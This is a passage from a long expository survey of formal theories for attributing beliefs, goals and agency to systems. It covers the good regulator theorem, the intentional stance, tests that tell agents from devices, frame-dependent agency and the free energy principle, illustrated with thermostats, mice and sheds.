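To check that these beliefs change properly, imagine someone who knows that the world is in one of the states in a set B. She takes an action a and then gets a reading s. She can work out which states are now possible by keeping every state that the action could have led to from B while producing that reading. Virgo and colleagues call the result update(B, a, s). If r(x) is the action that the device takes in state x, and u(x, s) is its next state after the reading s, the belief map is consistent when

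update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The new belief may therefore be vaguer than the evidence requires, which Virgo and colleagues describe as permission to forget, but it must not exclude anything the evidence leaves open.

| State and belief | Temperatures it expects next | Reading | New state and belief |
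|---|---|---|---|
| On: 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 | 20 | On: 19 or 20 |
| On: 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 | 21 | Off: 20 or 21 |
| Off: 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | 20 | Off: 20 or 21 |
| Off: 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | 19 | On: 19 or 20 |

In every row, the reading gives the temperature exactly, but the belief that follows leaves two possibilities, because a switch with two positions can't store the number. The interpretation works only if beliefs can forget some of what the reading gave. The device is on after some readings of 19 and after some readings of 20, so no single exact belief could fit the "on" position.

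The condition also does not constrain beliefs after a surprising reading. Suppose somebody lights a fire while the heater is on, and the next reading is 23. According to the attributed beliefs, this reading is impossible, so no state is compatible with it and the left-hand side of the condition is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so any new belief satisfies the condition. The device switches off and, on this interpretation, believes that the room is at 20 or 21, even though it has just read 23.

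The observer attributes wants as well. The *normative map* φ assigns to each device state the room states in which its goal is satisfied:

φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}

For this thermostat, φ gives 19, 20 or 21 in both positions. Virgo and colleagues call a system a *subjective good regulator* if it always believes that its goal is satisfied. Formally, the system must have a consistent belief map, ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) must hold for every state x, and at least one state must have a non-empty belief.

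This makes the attributed beliefs quite unlike the ones McCarthy had in mind. His thermostat turned on the heat because it believed the room was too cold, a belief the thermostat in the theorem never has. When that thermostat switches on at 19 °C, it believes that the room is at 19 or 20, which is its goal, and its action keeps the room there. An interpretation map also couldn't give it all three of McCarthy's beliefs, because a device with two states can have at most two beliefs.

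### The theorem and what it proves

According to the theorem, a device is a good regulator of its environment, with good set G and regulating set R, exactly when it is a subjective good regulator with the maps ψ and φ read off from R and G. The model in this interpretation is the environment itself. The proof matches the parts of one definition with the parts of the other:

1. R is non-empty exactly when at least one device state has a non-empty belief, since the pairs in R are what the beliefs list.
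2. R lies inside G exactly when every belief ψ(x) lies inside φ(x), for the same reason.
3. The system never leaves R exactly when ψ is consistent. Take any pair (x, y) in R. The device acts, the environment moves to y′ and produces a reading s, and the device moves to x′. Staying in R means that (x′, y′) is also in R, which is another way of saying that y′ is among the states that x′ believes possible. Consistency requires the same thing.

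The proof needs none of the extra assumptions that limit the internal model principle, and it covers every good regulator, whereas Conant and Ashby's covers only the simplest optimal ones. It is short because the two sides of the theorem are nearly equivalent. Virgo and colleagues describe the two maps as R and G "in disguise". A sceptic could object that the beliefs add nothing to the regulating set, and that the theorem shows only how to redescribe successful regulation in terms of belief. Virgo and colleagues see this as a strength, and suggest that models and physical coupling are two aspects of the same thing.

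The regulating set pairs thermostat states with temperatures, so an observer could also attribute beliefs to the room by listing the thermostat states that go with each temperature. The observer would then say that at 19 °C the room believes the thermostat is on, at 21 °C it believes the thermostat is off, and at 20 °C it is unsure. Calling the thermostat the regulator is part of the observer's stance. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regulation is almost symmetrical between the agent and its environment.

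The good set can restrict the device's state instead of the environment's. For an animal that regulates its body temperature, the good set might include only pairs in which the animal's blood is warm enough, whatever the weather. The beliefs an observer attributes to the animal are still about the weather. Virgo and colleagues conclude informally that anything that regulates itself well must, in their sense, have a model of its surroundings.

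The theorem covers only systems that change in discrete steps without randomness, and it requires regulation to succeed at every step forever. If the thermostat's contacts could stick while the heater was on, even once in a century, and one counted that as a possible next step, the room could keep warming and there would be no regulating set.

### Different choices, different beliefs

The theorem lets an observer use the true environment as the model, but she may choose a different model. She also has to choose a regulating set, and there may be many. The table shows some results for the same thermostat.

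| What the observer assumes | Belief when on | Belief when off |
|---|---|---|
| The room above, with the regulating set above | 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 |
| The same room, a good set from 19 to 25 and the largest regulating set | 19 to 24 | 20 to 25 |
| A stronger heater that adds 2 °C a step | 19 | 20 or 21 |
| A thermometer that reads 1 °C too high | 18 or 19 | 19 or 20 |

In the second row, the observer allows for starting temperatures that the device would soon leave behind. For example, if the room starts at 24 °C with the heater on, it warms to 25 °C and then cools for several steps, but stays within the good set. The extra temperatures make the beliefs vaguer.

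The stronger heater makes one of the beliefs more precise. It now warms the room from 19 to 21 in one step, then the device switches off and the room cools to 20 and then 19. The device is on only at 19, so the belief attributed to "on" is that the room is at exactly 19.

An observer could attribute this belief to the thermostat even in the room with the weak heater. The thermostat would then expect a reading of 21 after heating from 19. It would get 20, which its model rules out, and would still believe that the room was at 19. The consistency condition allows this because it requires only that the beliefs fit the model, not that the model fit the room. Most people would call this a bad interpretation of a thermostat that works well, but it satisfies the definition.

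### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop keeps a door open, so it is a good regulator if the good set consists of situations in which the door is open. It has only one internal state, and the theorem applies to it as it does to any other regulator.

Suppose the doorstop holds the door open in any wind below a certain strength, and the wind always stays below that strength. The regulating set, R, contains every combination of such a wind and an open door. The doorstop has only one state, and an observer attributes to that state the belief that the world is in R. The belief stays the same at the next step. Virgo and colleagues explain that this is consistent because if the world is in R now, it will still be in R at the next step.

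An observer can attribute an arbitrarily complicated model to a doorstop, such as one that includes the weather over the Atlantic and the habits of everyone who uses the door. But the doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it can't vary with any of these things. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial and say it isn't necessarily a good idea to take it seriously.

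They contrast the doorstop with a detective who looks for clues and questions witnesses until she knows who did it. If four people had a key to the house, the interpretation assigns her initial state the belief that any of them might be guilty. When she learns that one was abroad, she moves to a state whose belief leaves three suspects, and she interviews one of them instead. What she finds changes her beliefs, which guide what she investigates next. The theorem covers her and the doorstop for the same reason, but in her case the interpretation describes something worth knowing.

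The thermostat falls between them. Its beliefs change with its readings, and its switch position rules out one of three temperatures. Virgo and colleagues describe such systems as more or less "intertwined" with their environments, but don't define a measure of this. Conant and Ashby had inferred that designers should always start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues conclude that this doesn't follow from a theorem of this kind. The doorstop shows why, since a carpenter can make one by cutting a wedge, without first building a model.

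### Internal models that ignore the evidence

The abstract version of the internal model principle defines a model as a mapping from world states to controller states that preserves how the states change. Baltieri and colleagues reverse this mapping to attribute beliefs, assigning each controller state the belief that the world is in one of the states that map to it.

Suppose a greenhouse's surroundings cycle through morning, noon, evening and night, while its controller alternates between two states, A and B. If morning and evening map to A, and noon and night map to B, then each change in the surroundings maps to a change in the controller. In reverse, the mapping assigns the belief "morning or evening" to A and "noon or night" to B.

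The controller moves from A to B whatever happens, whereas somebody in state A who knew the order of the day and learned that it was morning would conclude that noon comes next. Baltieri and colleagues make the interpretation consistent by attributing to the controller a less precise model of the day, in which either noon or night can follow morning. Under that model, learning that it is morning gives no information about what comes next, so a correct reasoner would ignore it too.

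The interpretation therefore makes no real use of the controller's inputs. This follows from the internal model principle's assumption that a controller receives no useful signal once regulation is perfect. The beliefs also never overlap, because each state of the world maps to only one controller state. The thermostat's beliefs depend on what it reads, and they overlap because 20 °C is possible whether it is on or off. So the thermostat, which the internal model principle does not cover, can still be interpreted as having beliefs, and this interpretation is slightly less trivial than the greenhouse controller's.

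Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the engineers' definition of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view, but one could equally conclude that the Bayesian definition is too generous. Every controller with a model in the engineers' sense can be interpreted as having beliefs, but so can many systems without one. An observer therefore learns less about how a controller works by finding such an interpretation than by finding an internal model.

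### Systems that seem to solve a problem

A thermostat in the 2025 theorem only has to keep its goal satisfied. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask when an observer can interpret a system as acting optimally. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden and the solver gets clues about it from sensors. Each action may change the state and brings a reward that depends on the state in which the action is taken. A solution maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

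Biehl and Virgo say that a system can be interpreted as solving such a problem if its internal states have a consistent interpretation as beliefs about the hidden state, and its output in each internal state is the best action for somebody with that belief. The hidden state and the rewards need not exist in the physical world. The rewards are part of the interpretation, and the system never receives them.

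One example pairs a machine with a decision problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1. It produces one output if m is below 0.1188 and another otherwise, and each of its two possible inputs changes m according to a fixed formula. An engineer could describe the machine completely without mentioning beliefs. But m also equals the probability that a reasoner facing Sondik's problem should give to one of its two hidden states, and the output switches at the same value of m as the best action does. An observer can therefore say that when m is 0.1, the machine is 10 per cent sure of that hidden state and takes the best action given that belief.

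Dennett asked whether treating a system as rational helps to predict it. Biehl and Virgo instead ask whether a rational interpretation would be consistent with how the system's internal states change. They assume that the observer already knows exactly how those states change, which they admit is a strong assumption, so someone who can apply their test does not need the interpretation to make predictions. But a Martian physicist and a human being would get the same answer from the test, which is what Dennett wanted from his own account.

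The model is part of the observer's interpretation, so the machine may act optimally in the problem the observer imagines and badly in the real world. Biehl and Virgo also allow an observer to attribute actions to a machine with no outputs. Under that interpretation, the machine believes it is influencing the world and its beliefs change consistently, though it never does anything.

### Why behaviour can't mark off agents

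Observers often have no access to a system's internal states. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) therefore start from behaviour alone. They assume the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, not just the ones it has received.

A *teleo-environment* combines a goal and a set of beliefs. It is an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions and produces a hidden signal of success or failure at each step. A system behaves optimally if it maximises the probability of succeeding at least once. If its behaviour is optimal for some teleo-environment, an observer can consistently attribute the corresponding goal and beliefs to it.

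An observer can always find some attribution that fits a system, because every behaviour is optimal in an environment where success is certain whatever the system does. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic behaviour is also *uniquely* optimal in some environment, meaning that no other behaviour would do as well there. Requiring unique optimality therefore does not single out real agents. The proof uses an imagined environment in which the system permanently loses all chance of success as soon as it departs from its actual behaviour.

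A music box is uniquely optimal in a world where a single wrong note means failure. An observer can say that it plays its tune because it believes it is in such a world and wants to succeed. She can give the same kind of explanation for a thermostat that switches the heating off at 21 °C, or for one wired backwards that switches it on at 21 °C and overheats the room.

Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal in this way. If tossing a coin to choose between two actions is optimal, each action must be just as good by itself, so a system that always takes one of them does as well as the coin-tosser. But this separates deterministic systems from random ones, and nobody thinks that is what distinguishes agents from other things.

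McGregor and colleagues show that a random policy can be uniquely best among policies without memory. They use a version of the following puzzle. A driver has to take the second of two identical turnings but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns, he takes the wrong one, and if he never turns, he misses both. If he turns with probability p each time, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

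They describe their result as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", because it rules out recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), a companion paper with the proofs, contrasts this with earlier work by Orseau and colleagues, who described algorithms for telling agents from non-agents by their behaviour. Those algorithms need the classes of agents and non-agents to be well defined beforehand. The theorem leaves open whether there is a good reason to define the classes one way rather than another.

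Attributions from behaviour also tend to mix beliefs with wants. Suppose a device's first move succeeds nine times in ten. If it succeeds, the device goes to place X, where pressing button A would bring another success. If it fails, the device goes to place Y, where only button B brings success. The device can't tell the places apart. Only one success counts, so its choice doesn't matter if it is in X, where it has already succeeded, and it should press B in case it is in Y.

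An observer who sees the device press B can say it is certain of being in Y, although anyone with the same evidence should bet nine to one on X. In general, McGregor and colleagues show that she can always update the attributed beliefs by Bayes' theorem if she also attributes to the system the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. They call this *value-laden filtering*. Alternatively, she can define the goal so that later successes don't count. She can then say that the device reasonably believes it is probably in X, and presses B because only that button could still make a difference. Both attributions fit everything the device would ever do.

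### What the observer chooses and what she finds out

In the 2025 theorem, the observer decides which system to treat as the agent, where its boundary lies, and what it is trying to do. She decides how it does this by choosing a regulating set. She may also choose a model that differs from the real environment. Virgo and colleagues don't consider any of these choices a property of the system.

Once an observer has chosen an interpretation, the system's dynamics determine whether it is consistent. Suppose she swaps the thermostat's beliefs, so that "on" means 20 or 21 and "off" means 19 or 20. From "on", heating leads to 21 or 22. A reading of 22 switches the device off, but the belief assigned to "off" excludes 22. The interpretation is therefore inconsistent for this room, and anyone who measured how the device and the room behave could show this.

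McCarthy proposed that a machine believes whatever every reasonably good interpretation assigns to it. With the real room as the model and a good set from 19 to 25, every belief assigned to "on" puts the temperature between 19 and 24, so the thermostat would believe that much when it is on. If observers may also vary the environment, the interpretations no longer share even this belief, because an observer who assumes a thermometer with a large enough error can assign almost any temperature to either position. The only facts left about the thermostat alone are a long list of conditionals, each giving a belief that an observer could attribute to it if she assumed a certain room and a certain goal.

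The attributed beliefs are also coarser than human ones. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, someone believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but doesn't believe that this number squared is 49. Their mathematics can't distinguish these beliefs, since both are true in exactly the same situations. With the sets of states that Virgo and colleagues use, "the room is at 20 °C" and "the room is at 68 °F" are likewise the same belief, so no feature of the switch could justify attributing one without the other.

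Virgo and colleagues mention some ways of reducing the observer's role. Mathematicians could study all possible boundaries, goals and regulating sets together instead of choosing one of each, or find a numerical measure of which choices are better. Biologists might argue that some choices are more fundamental than others, and that an organism's good set consists of the states in which it still exists. A bacterium would then have a goal that nobody had to choose for it, but somebody would still have to decide where the bacterium ends and which changes it could undergo and remain the same bacterium. The proposal would also need some further reason to count the bacterium's continued existence as a goal, since a doorstop continues to exist too.

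## What makes one attribution better than another

Consistency is too weak a test of an attribution, because an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to a doorstop, or treat a thermostat wired backwards as an agent that wants to overheat the room, without learning anything about either. Researchers have therefore looked for further tests of whether an attribution is worth making. Some measure how well the attribution summarises or predicts what a system does, while others depend on what would happen to the system or its behaviour if circumstances changed.

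### Patterns seen through noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explained what makes a pattern real by using pictures of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, so that the picture shows five black bars. Random noise flips some of the dots. Anyone can transmit the picture exactly by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, but it is often shorter to transmit the rule for the bars and then the exceptions. If noise flips a fraction r of the dots, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about

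900 × [−r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)] bits

The table shows the result for the noise levels that Dennett used.

| Dots flipped | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, whether or not anyone has found that description. In his example of bars drawn in dots, the bars are still real when noise flips a third of the dots. When noise flips half of them, mentioning the bars no longer makes the description shorter, and nobody could tell the picture from pure noise.

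Descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals can save far more work. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer who knew only the rule could predict the computer's next chess move by calculating every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. If she knew which groups of cells stood for which moves, she could instead look for a good move and predict that the computer would make it. This would save an enormous amount of work, though she would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might break the machine.

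Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones sees the bars and accepts that a third of the dots don't fit, while Brown finds a complicated regularity in what Jones calls noise and gets only 5 per cent wrong. Both bet at even odds on the colour of each new dot. On average, Jones gains 0.34 of his stake per bet and Brown gains 0.90. But if Brown's calculations take three times as long, Jones earns slightly more in the same time. Dennett concluded that neither need be mistaken. Which pattern is better depends on how much is lost through errors and how long the calculations take.

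In a harder case, Brown and Jones attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman, Ella. Both predict her behavior well, though they succeed on different occasions, and neither can find a pattern in the other's successes that would improve his own account. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones can count this as one of the errors he had allowed for, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which beliefs were really hers, in which case the choice would be up to the observer. But he did not think every interpretation was defensible. An observer who has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, and then explain why, has a bad interpretation.

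Dennett granted that a close look at what was happening in Ella just before she acted would favour Brown, but he regarded this as abandoning the intentional stance for a lower one. A defender of the representation-first view could answer that the deeper fact about which attribution is correct is found at that lower level.

Finding a real pattern reveals little about what produced it, though. Dennett made similar bars by scattering dots most densely around five centres. He then repeatedly picked a tiny slit at random and changed all the dots in it to the colour most of them already had. This sharpened the blurred bands into bars with clear edges, although no rule specified those edges. Likewise, people's behaviour may fit definite beliefs even if their brains contain no equally definite structures.

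The test is too permissive to identify beliefs by itself. A log of temperatures and heater settings contains a real pattern, because the rule "on below 19.5 °C, off above 20.5 °C" is much shorter than the list of settings. Adding that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 °C doesn't shorten the description further.

An observer can also make a description look short by hiding the complexity in her interpretation of the data. Dennett considered giving each picture a one-letter name, but noted that naming every possible picture would require names 900 bits long. Millhouse (2021), in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, proposes a criterion for the interpretation itself. If a physical system instantiates a pattern well, a short program can compute the interpretation. An observer could still read a game of chess into the changing states of a rock, but her program would have to contain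 the moves. However, the length of a program depends partly on the programming language, so this criterion also leaves the observer some choice.

### Weighing an agent against a device

Instead of asking whether an attribution shortens a description at all, one can compare it with a rival. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this with Bayes' rule. They call a system a *device* when they describe it by its responses to inputs, and an *agent* when they describe it by the goal it pursues. They give both descriptions the same probability at the start. After they observe some behaviour, the probability that the system is an agent is

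P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a maze containing four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these, and about 10¹⁴ ways of assigning a move to each. If the triangle is an agent, it wants to reach one particular balloon and usually takes a shortest route. Both descriptions allow for errors, and the calculation averages over different error rates. The experimenters chose the triangle's path and calculated which description fitted it better.

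| What the triangle does | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns when it meets a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The results mostly match what people would say. A rule about turning is enough to explain the path of the triangle that turns at walls, though it might seem to want to avoid them. The roundabout route still counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach, and a device would have been even less likely to take that path. The random path shows a limitation of the method, which can only pick the better of two descriptions, even when neither fits well, as with random movement.

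The result can also depend on which agents the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, this path favors the device description by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the same path favored the agent description by about 700 trillion to one.

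Only four goals were available in this maze. If running in circles had been one of them, an agent description could have fitted the circles perfectly. McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some imagined goal and environment, so a long enough list of goals would include one for every such path. The device description can still be more probable under Bayes' rule, but only if the observer gives contrived goals a low enough probability before seeing the evidence.

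A natural choice is to make goals and devices less probable the longer their descriptions are. Orseau and colleagues point out that this causes a problem if devices include all possible programs. Some of those programs work out the best way to reach a goal, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. The observer can also make devices less probable the longer they spend calculating, but if agents' planning time isn't counted in the same way, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating for this, for example by counting each bit of a goal's description twice. The adjustment is reasonable, but it changes which systems count as agents.

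Orseau and colleagues suggest, without calculating its odds, that the thermostat is on a "knife edge", because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They contrast it with the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network can play well by only reacting to the board, without searching ahead. But its mechanical description is mostly a huge list of numbers, while the goal of winning at Go is easy to state.

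### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as something that wants to stop it, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They therefore define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

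In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it steps left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, or changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four. The better step is then to the left. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and switches is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

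Further experiments can show what the mouse wants better than watching a single path, which fits many goals. The experimenter can make the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse is. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

For a thermostat, the equivalent experiment is to replace the heater with a cooler. When the room falls below 19.5 °C, the thermostat turns the cooler on, the room gets colder still, and the cooler never turns off. The finished thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues say it is not an agent. It does run the heater for longer when someone opens a window, but it is still following the same rule.

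However, the designers would probably have designed the device differently if they had known it would control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy is usually frozen once training ends. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. By this reasoning, AlphaGo's frozen network would presumably not be an agent, although Orseau and colleagues used it as an example of something that strongly invites the intentional stance.

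Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But almost anything that people choose for a purpose passes the test for agency if those people are counted as part of the system. The owner of the frost-free greenhouse would have bought a controller instead of a brick if open vents had let the plants freeze. The brick and its owner together therefore count as an agent, even though only the owner adapts.

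The test also depends on how the experimenter models the situation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the model leaves out the cheese, their procedure will identify the mouse's position as what the mouse wants. If a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more basic objection. The procedure needs separate variables for the rules that govern a situation, such as the mouse's policy or the slipperiness of the ice, but Kenton and colleagues don't define what distinguishes these variables from others. A modeller can describe essentially the same situation with or without such variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that includes them.

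### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that observers can't avoid such choices. They start from four conditions for agency, based largely on work by Barandiaran and others, and argue that each requires a choice. They call the set of four choices a *reference frame*.

| Condition for agency | What the observer chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
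| The system has a boundary | Where the boundary lies | A person using a stick may or may not include the stick. |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causes to include | A wall falls, but the energy comes from the wrecking ball. |
| It has a goal | Which goals count as meaningful | A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 °C could have that as its goal. |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule can give different outputs for different inputs. |

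The last row helps explain the disagreement about thermostats. Kenton and colleagues count a system as adapting only if its rule changes, so by their standard a thermostat never adapts. A cybernetician could be satisfied with any change in output, in which case a thermostat adapts every time the heater switches.

The argument about goals draws on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from a system's behaviour the rewards it seems to pursue. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, so researchers need an extra principle, such as a preference for simple rewards, to get a more interesting answer. Abel and colleagues treat this principle as part of the frame.

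They admit that they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof that agency depends on one. Their more specific claims are also weaker than their conclusion that every measurement of agency depends on a frame. About the source of action, for example, they claim only that two plausible choices of variables give different answers in some cases, which doesn't show that the answers differ in every case. A person who plans a journey, takes a detour when a road closes and changes her plan when the trains stop running will count as an agent in almost any plausible frame, whereas a thermostat's status depends on how the frame defines adapting.

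An answer can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger may be still relative to a train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Both descriptions are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Abel and colleagues offer no such conversion between their frames. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that Dennett's emphasis on usefulness could become a principle for choosing the frame that predicts or explains best.

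### Information that a system needs to survive

Many living things have a stake in what happens to them, which a thermostat seems to lack. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use this stake to define meaning without starting from a goal that an observer assigns. A system's state may be correlated with its environment and so carry a lot of information about it, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert count as meaningful only the information that the system needs to continue existing.

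Their test is to destroy the correlation and see whether the system lasts as well as before:

1. Start with the actual probabilities of each combination of system and environment.
2. Shuffle them, so that the same systems and environments occur as often as before but no longer match.
3. Let both versions run for a chosen time.
4. Compare how well the systems have maintained themselves.

Swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year, and swapping hurricanes between places with equally warm sea and cool air hardly affects whether they last the next hour. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where is more likely to die within a year if we move it to a different forest. The bird's memory contains meaningful information, while the rock and the hurricane have little or none. This swapping test would also distinguish the bird from a doorstop, which continues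 to exist whether or not its state matches anything around it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well a system maintains itself by its *viability*, defined as the negative of the entropy of its state at the end of the chosen time. They use entropy because living things can survive in only a tiny fraction of their possible states, so if probability is spread widely over those states, most of it must fall outside that fraction.

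In a simplified example, a bird has hidden its food in one of two trees, each equally likely, and will die if it looks in the wrong one. We count being alive as one state and being dead as 1,024 equally likely states. With its memory intact, the bird always survives, so the entropy of its state is zero. If we scramble its memory, the bird survives half the time, and the entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 bits. One bit of information about the trees therefore adds six bits of viability. The bird might also have 1,000 bits of information about the environment that don't affect its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would separate these bits from the meaningful one by scrambling as much information as possible without reducing viability.

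An ordinary thermostat does badly on this test. If we swap thermostats between warm and cold rooms, they are no more likely to fall apart. The temperature matters to the people in the room, but a thermostat doesn't need information about it to keep working. That seems to explain why its states mean less than a bird's. However, the result depends on who else is in the environment. If the owner throws away any thermostat that lets the room get cold, accurate readings do help a thermostat last.

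Survival is also a poor substitute for some goals. A honeybee that detects an intruder near the hive may sting it and die. Over the next hour, her information about the intruder shortens her life, so by this measure its value is negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe systems with negative values as behaving "pathologically", giving the example of a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. If we draw the boundary around the whole colony, the bee's information may help the system survive. But many human beliefs, such as those about whether Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, have no effect on survival under any natural boundary.

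As Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge, low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, just as it doesn't guarantee good regulation. They mention measuring viability as the probability that the system is in a state where it can maintain itself, but a scientist would have to specify those states, which is extremely difficult even for a bacterium.

They acknowledge that the observer still chooses the boundary, the length of time, the starting probabilities and the way of measuring viability. For example, a bird's memory of its food makes no difference to whether it survives the next second, but a great deal of difference over a winter. Once these choices are fixed, the effect of scrambling is a fact about the system and its environment, whatever interpretation the observer prefers. The observer therefore no longer chooses a goal for the system, but does choose what counts as the system and what counts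 as its survival.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend their approach by pointing out that almost any long-term goal requires staying in existence, and that their measure applies equally to rocks, people and galaxies. They also suggest that a researcher could choose the boundary, the time and the starting probabilities that yield the most meaningful information. Two researchers who used this rule and the same measure of viability could agree on whether to study the bee or the colony, but they would still need a reason to prefer this rule to others.

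## The free energy principle: is the model the organism's or the scientist's?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert asked which information a system needs in order to last. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues draw a much closer connection between lasting and knowing. Since 2006 they have developed the *free energy principle*, a mathematical framework for describing anything that keeps its characteristic condition behind a boundary, from a cell to a person. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the intuition that a system can stay in that condition despite disturbances only if its internal states "in some sense" model and infer what lies outside. The dispute is about whether the organism itself makes these inferences or whether they belong only to a scientist's description of it.

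### Inside, outside and boundary

The principle divides the world into internal states, external states and the *blanket* states between them. The usual example of a blanket is a cell's membrane. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) sets out the mathematics for a simple class of systems, which a windowless brick shed can illustrate.

Let μ be the number of degrees by which the air in the shed is above its usual temperature, b the same for the wall, and η the same for the air outdoors. The wall is a *Markov blanket* if the indoor temperature gives no further information about the outdoor temperature to somebody who already knows the wall's. In symbols,

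p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) × p(μ | b)

Suppose that when the wall is 2 degrees warmer than usual, the air outdoors is on average 4 degrees warmer than usual and the air indoors 1 degree warmer, and that other temperatures keep the same proportions. Somebody who knew only the indoor average could then multiply it by four to get the outdoor average. This rule is the *synchronisation map*, σ:

σ(μ(b)) = η(b)

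Here μ(b) and η(b) are the average internal and external states that go with the blanket state b. For the shed, σ(μ) = 4μ.

The map lets an observer assign beliefs to the shed. She assigns each indoor temperature a bell curve of outdoor temperatures. The curve is centred on 4μ, and its width matches the real spread of outdoor temperatures for a given wall temperature. When the indoor air is 1 degree warmer than usual, the shed "believes" that the outdoor air is about 4 degrees warmer than usual. This is an interpretation map like those discussed earlier, but once the observer has chosen her variables, the statistics of the shed and its surroundings determine the beliefs.

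The construction relies on several assumptions:

- A Markov blanket exists.
- The system is in a steady state, so the probabilities of its states don't change over time.
- The probabilities form a bell curve. Da Costa and colleagues say that one can approximate other smooth distributions by a bell curve near a peak.
- Blanket states that go with the same average internal state also go with the same average external state.

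The last assumption fails if the sun may shine on either of two walls of the shed. Morning sun on the east wall and evening sun on the west wall might warm the indoor air equally, so there could be no map from the indoor temperature to the sun's position.

The attributed beliefs are also correct only on average. If the wall is 2 degrees warmer than usual but the indoor air happens to be 1.3 degrees warmer, the belief attributed to the shed centres on 5.2 degrees, while the wall's temperature supports 4.

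*Free energy* measures how badly things are going, on this description:

F(b, μ) = D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)] − log p(b, μ)

D is the mismatch between the attributed belief q and the correct probabilities given the blanket, and it is zero when they agree. The other term, *surprisal*, is large when the system and its blanket are in a state that is rare for them, as when a fish is out of water. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) warns that this free energy is not a physical energy, despite its name.

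After a heatwave, the shed's free energy tends to fall as the shed returns to its usual temperatures. Da Costa and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of more complicated systems, and they explain that it occurs because common states have low free energy. A falling free energy therefore doesn't show that anything inside the shed is working out the weather.

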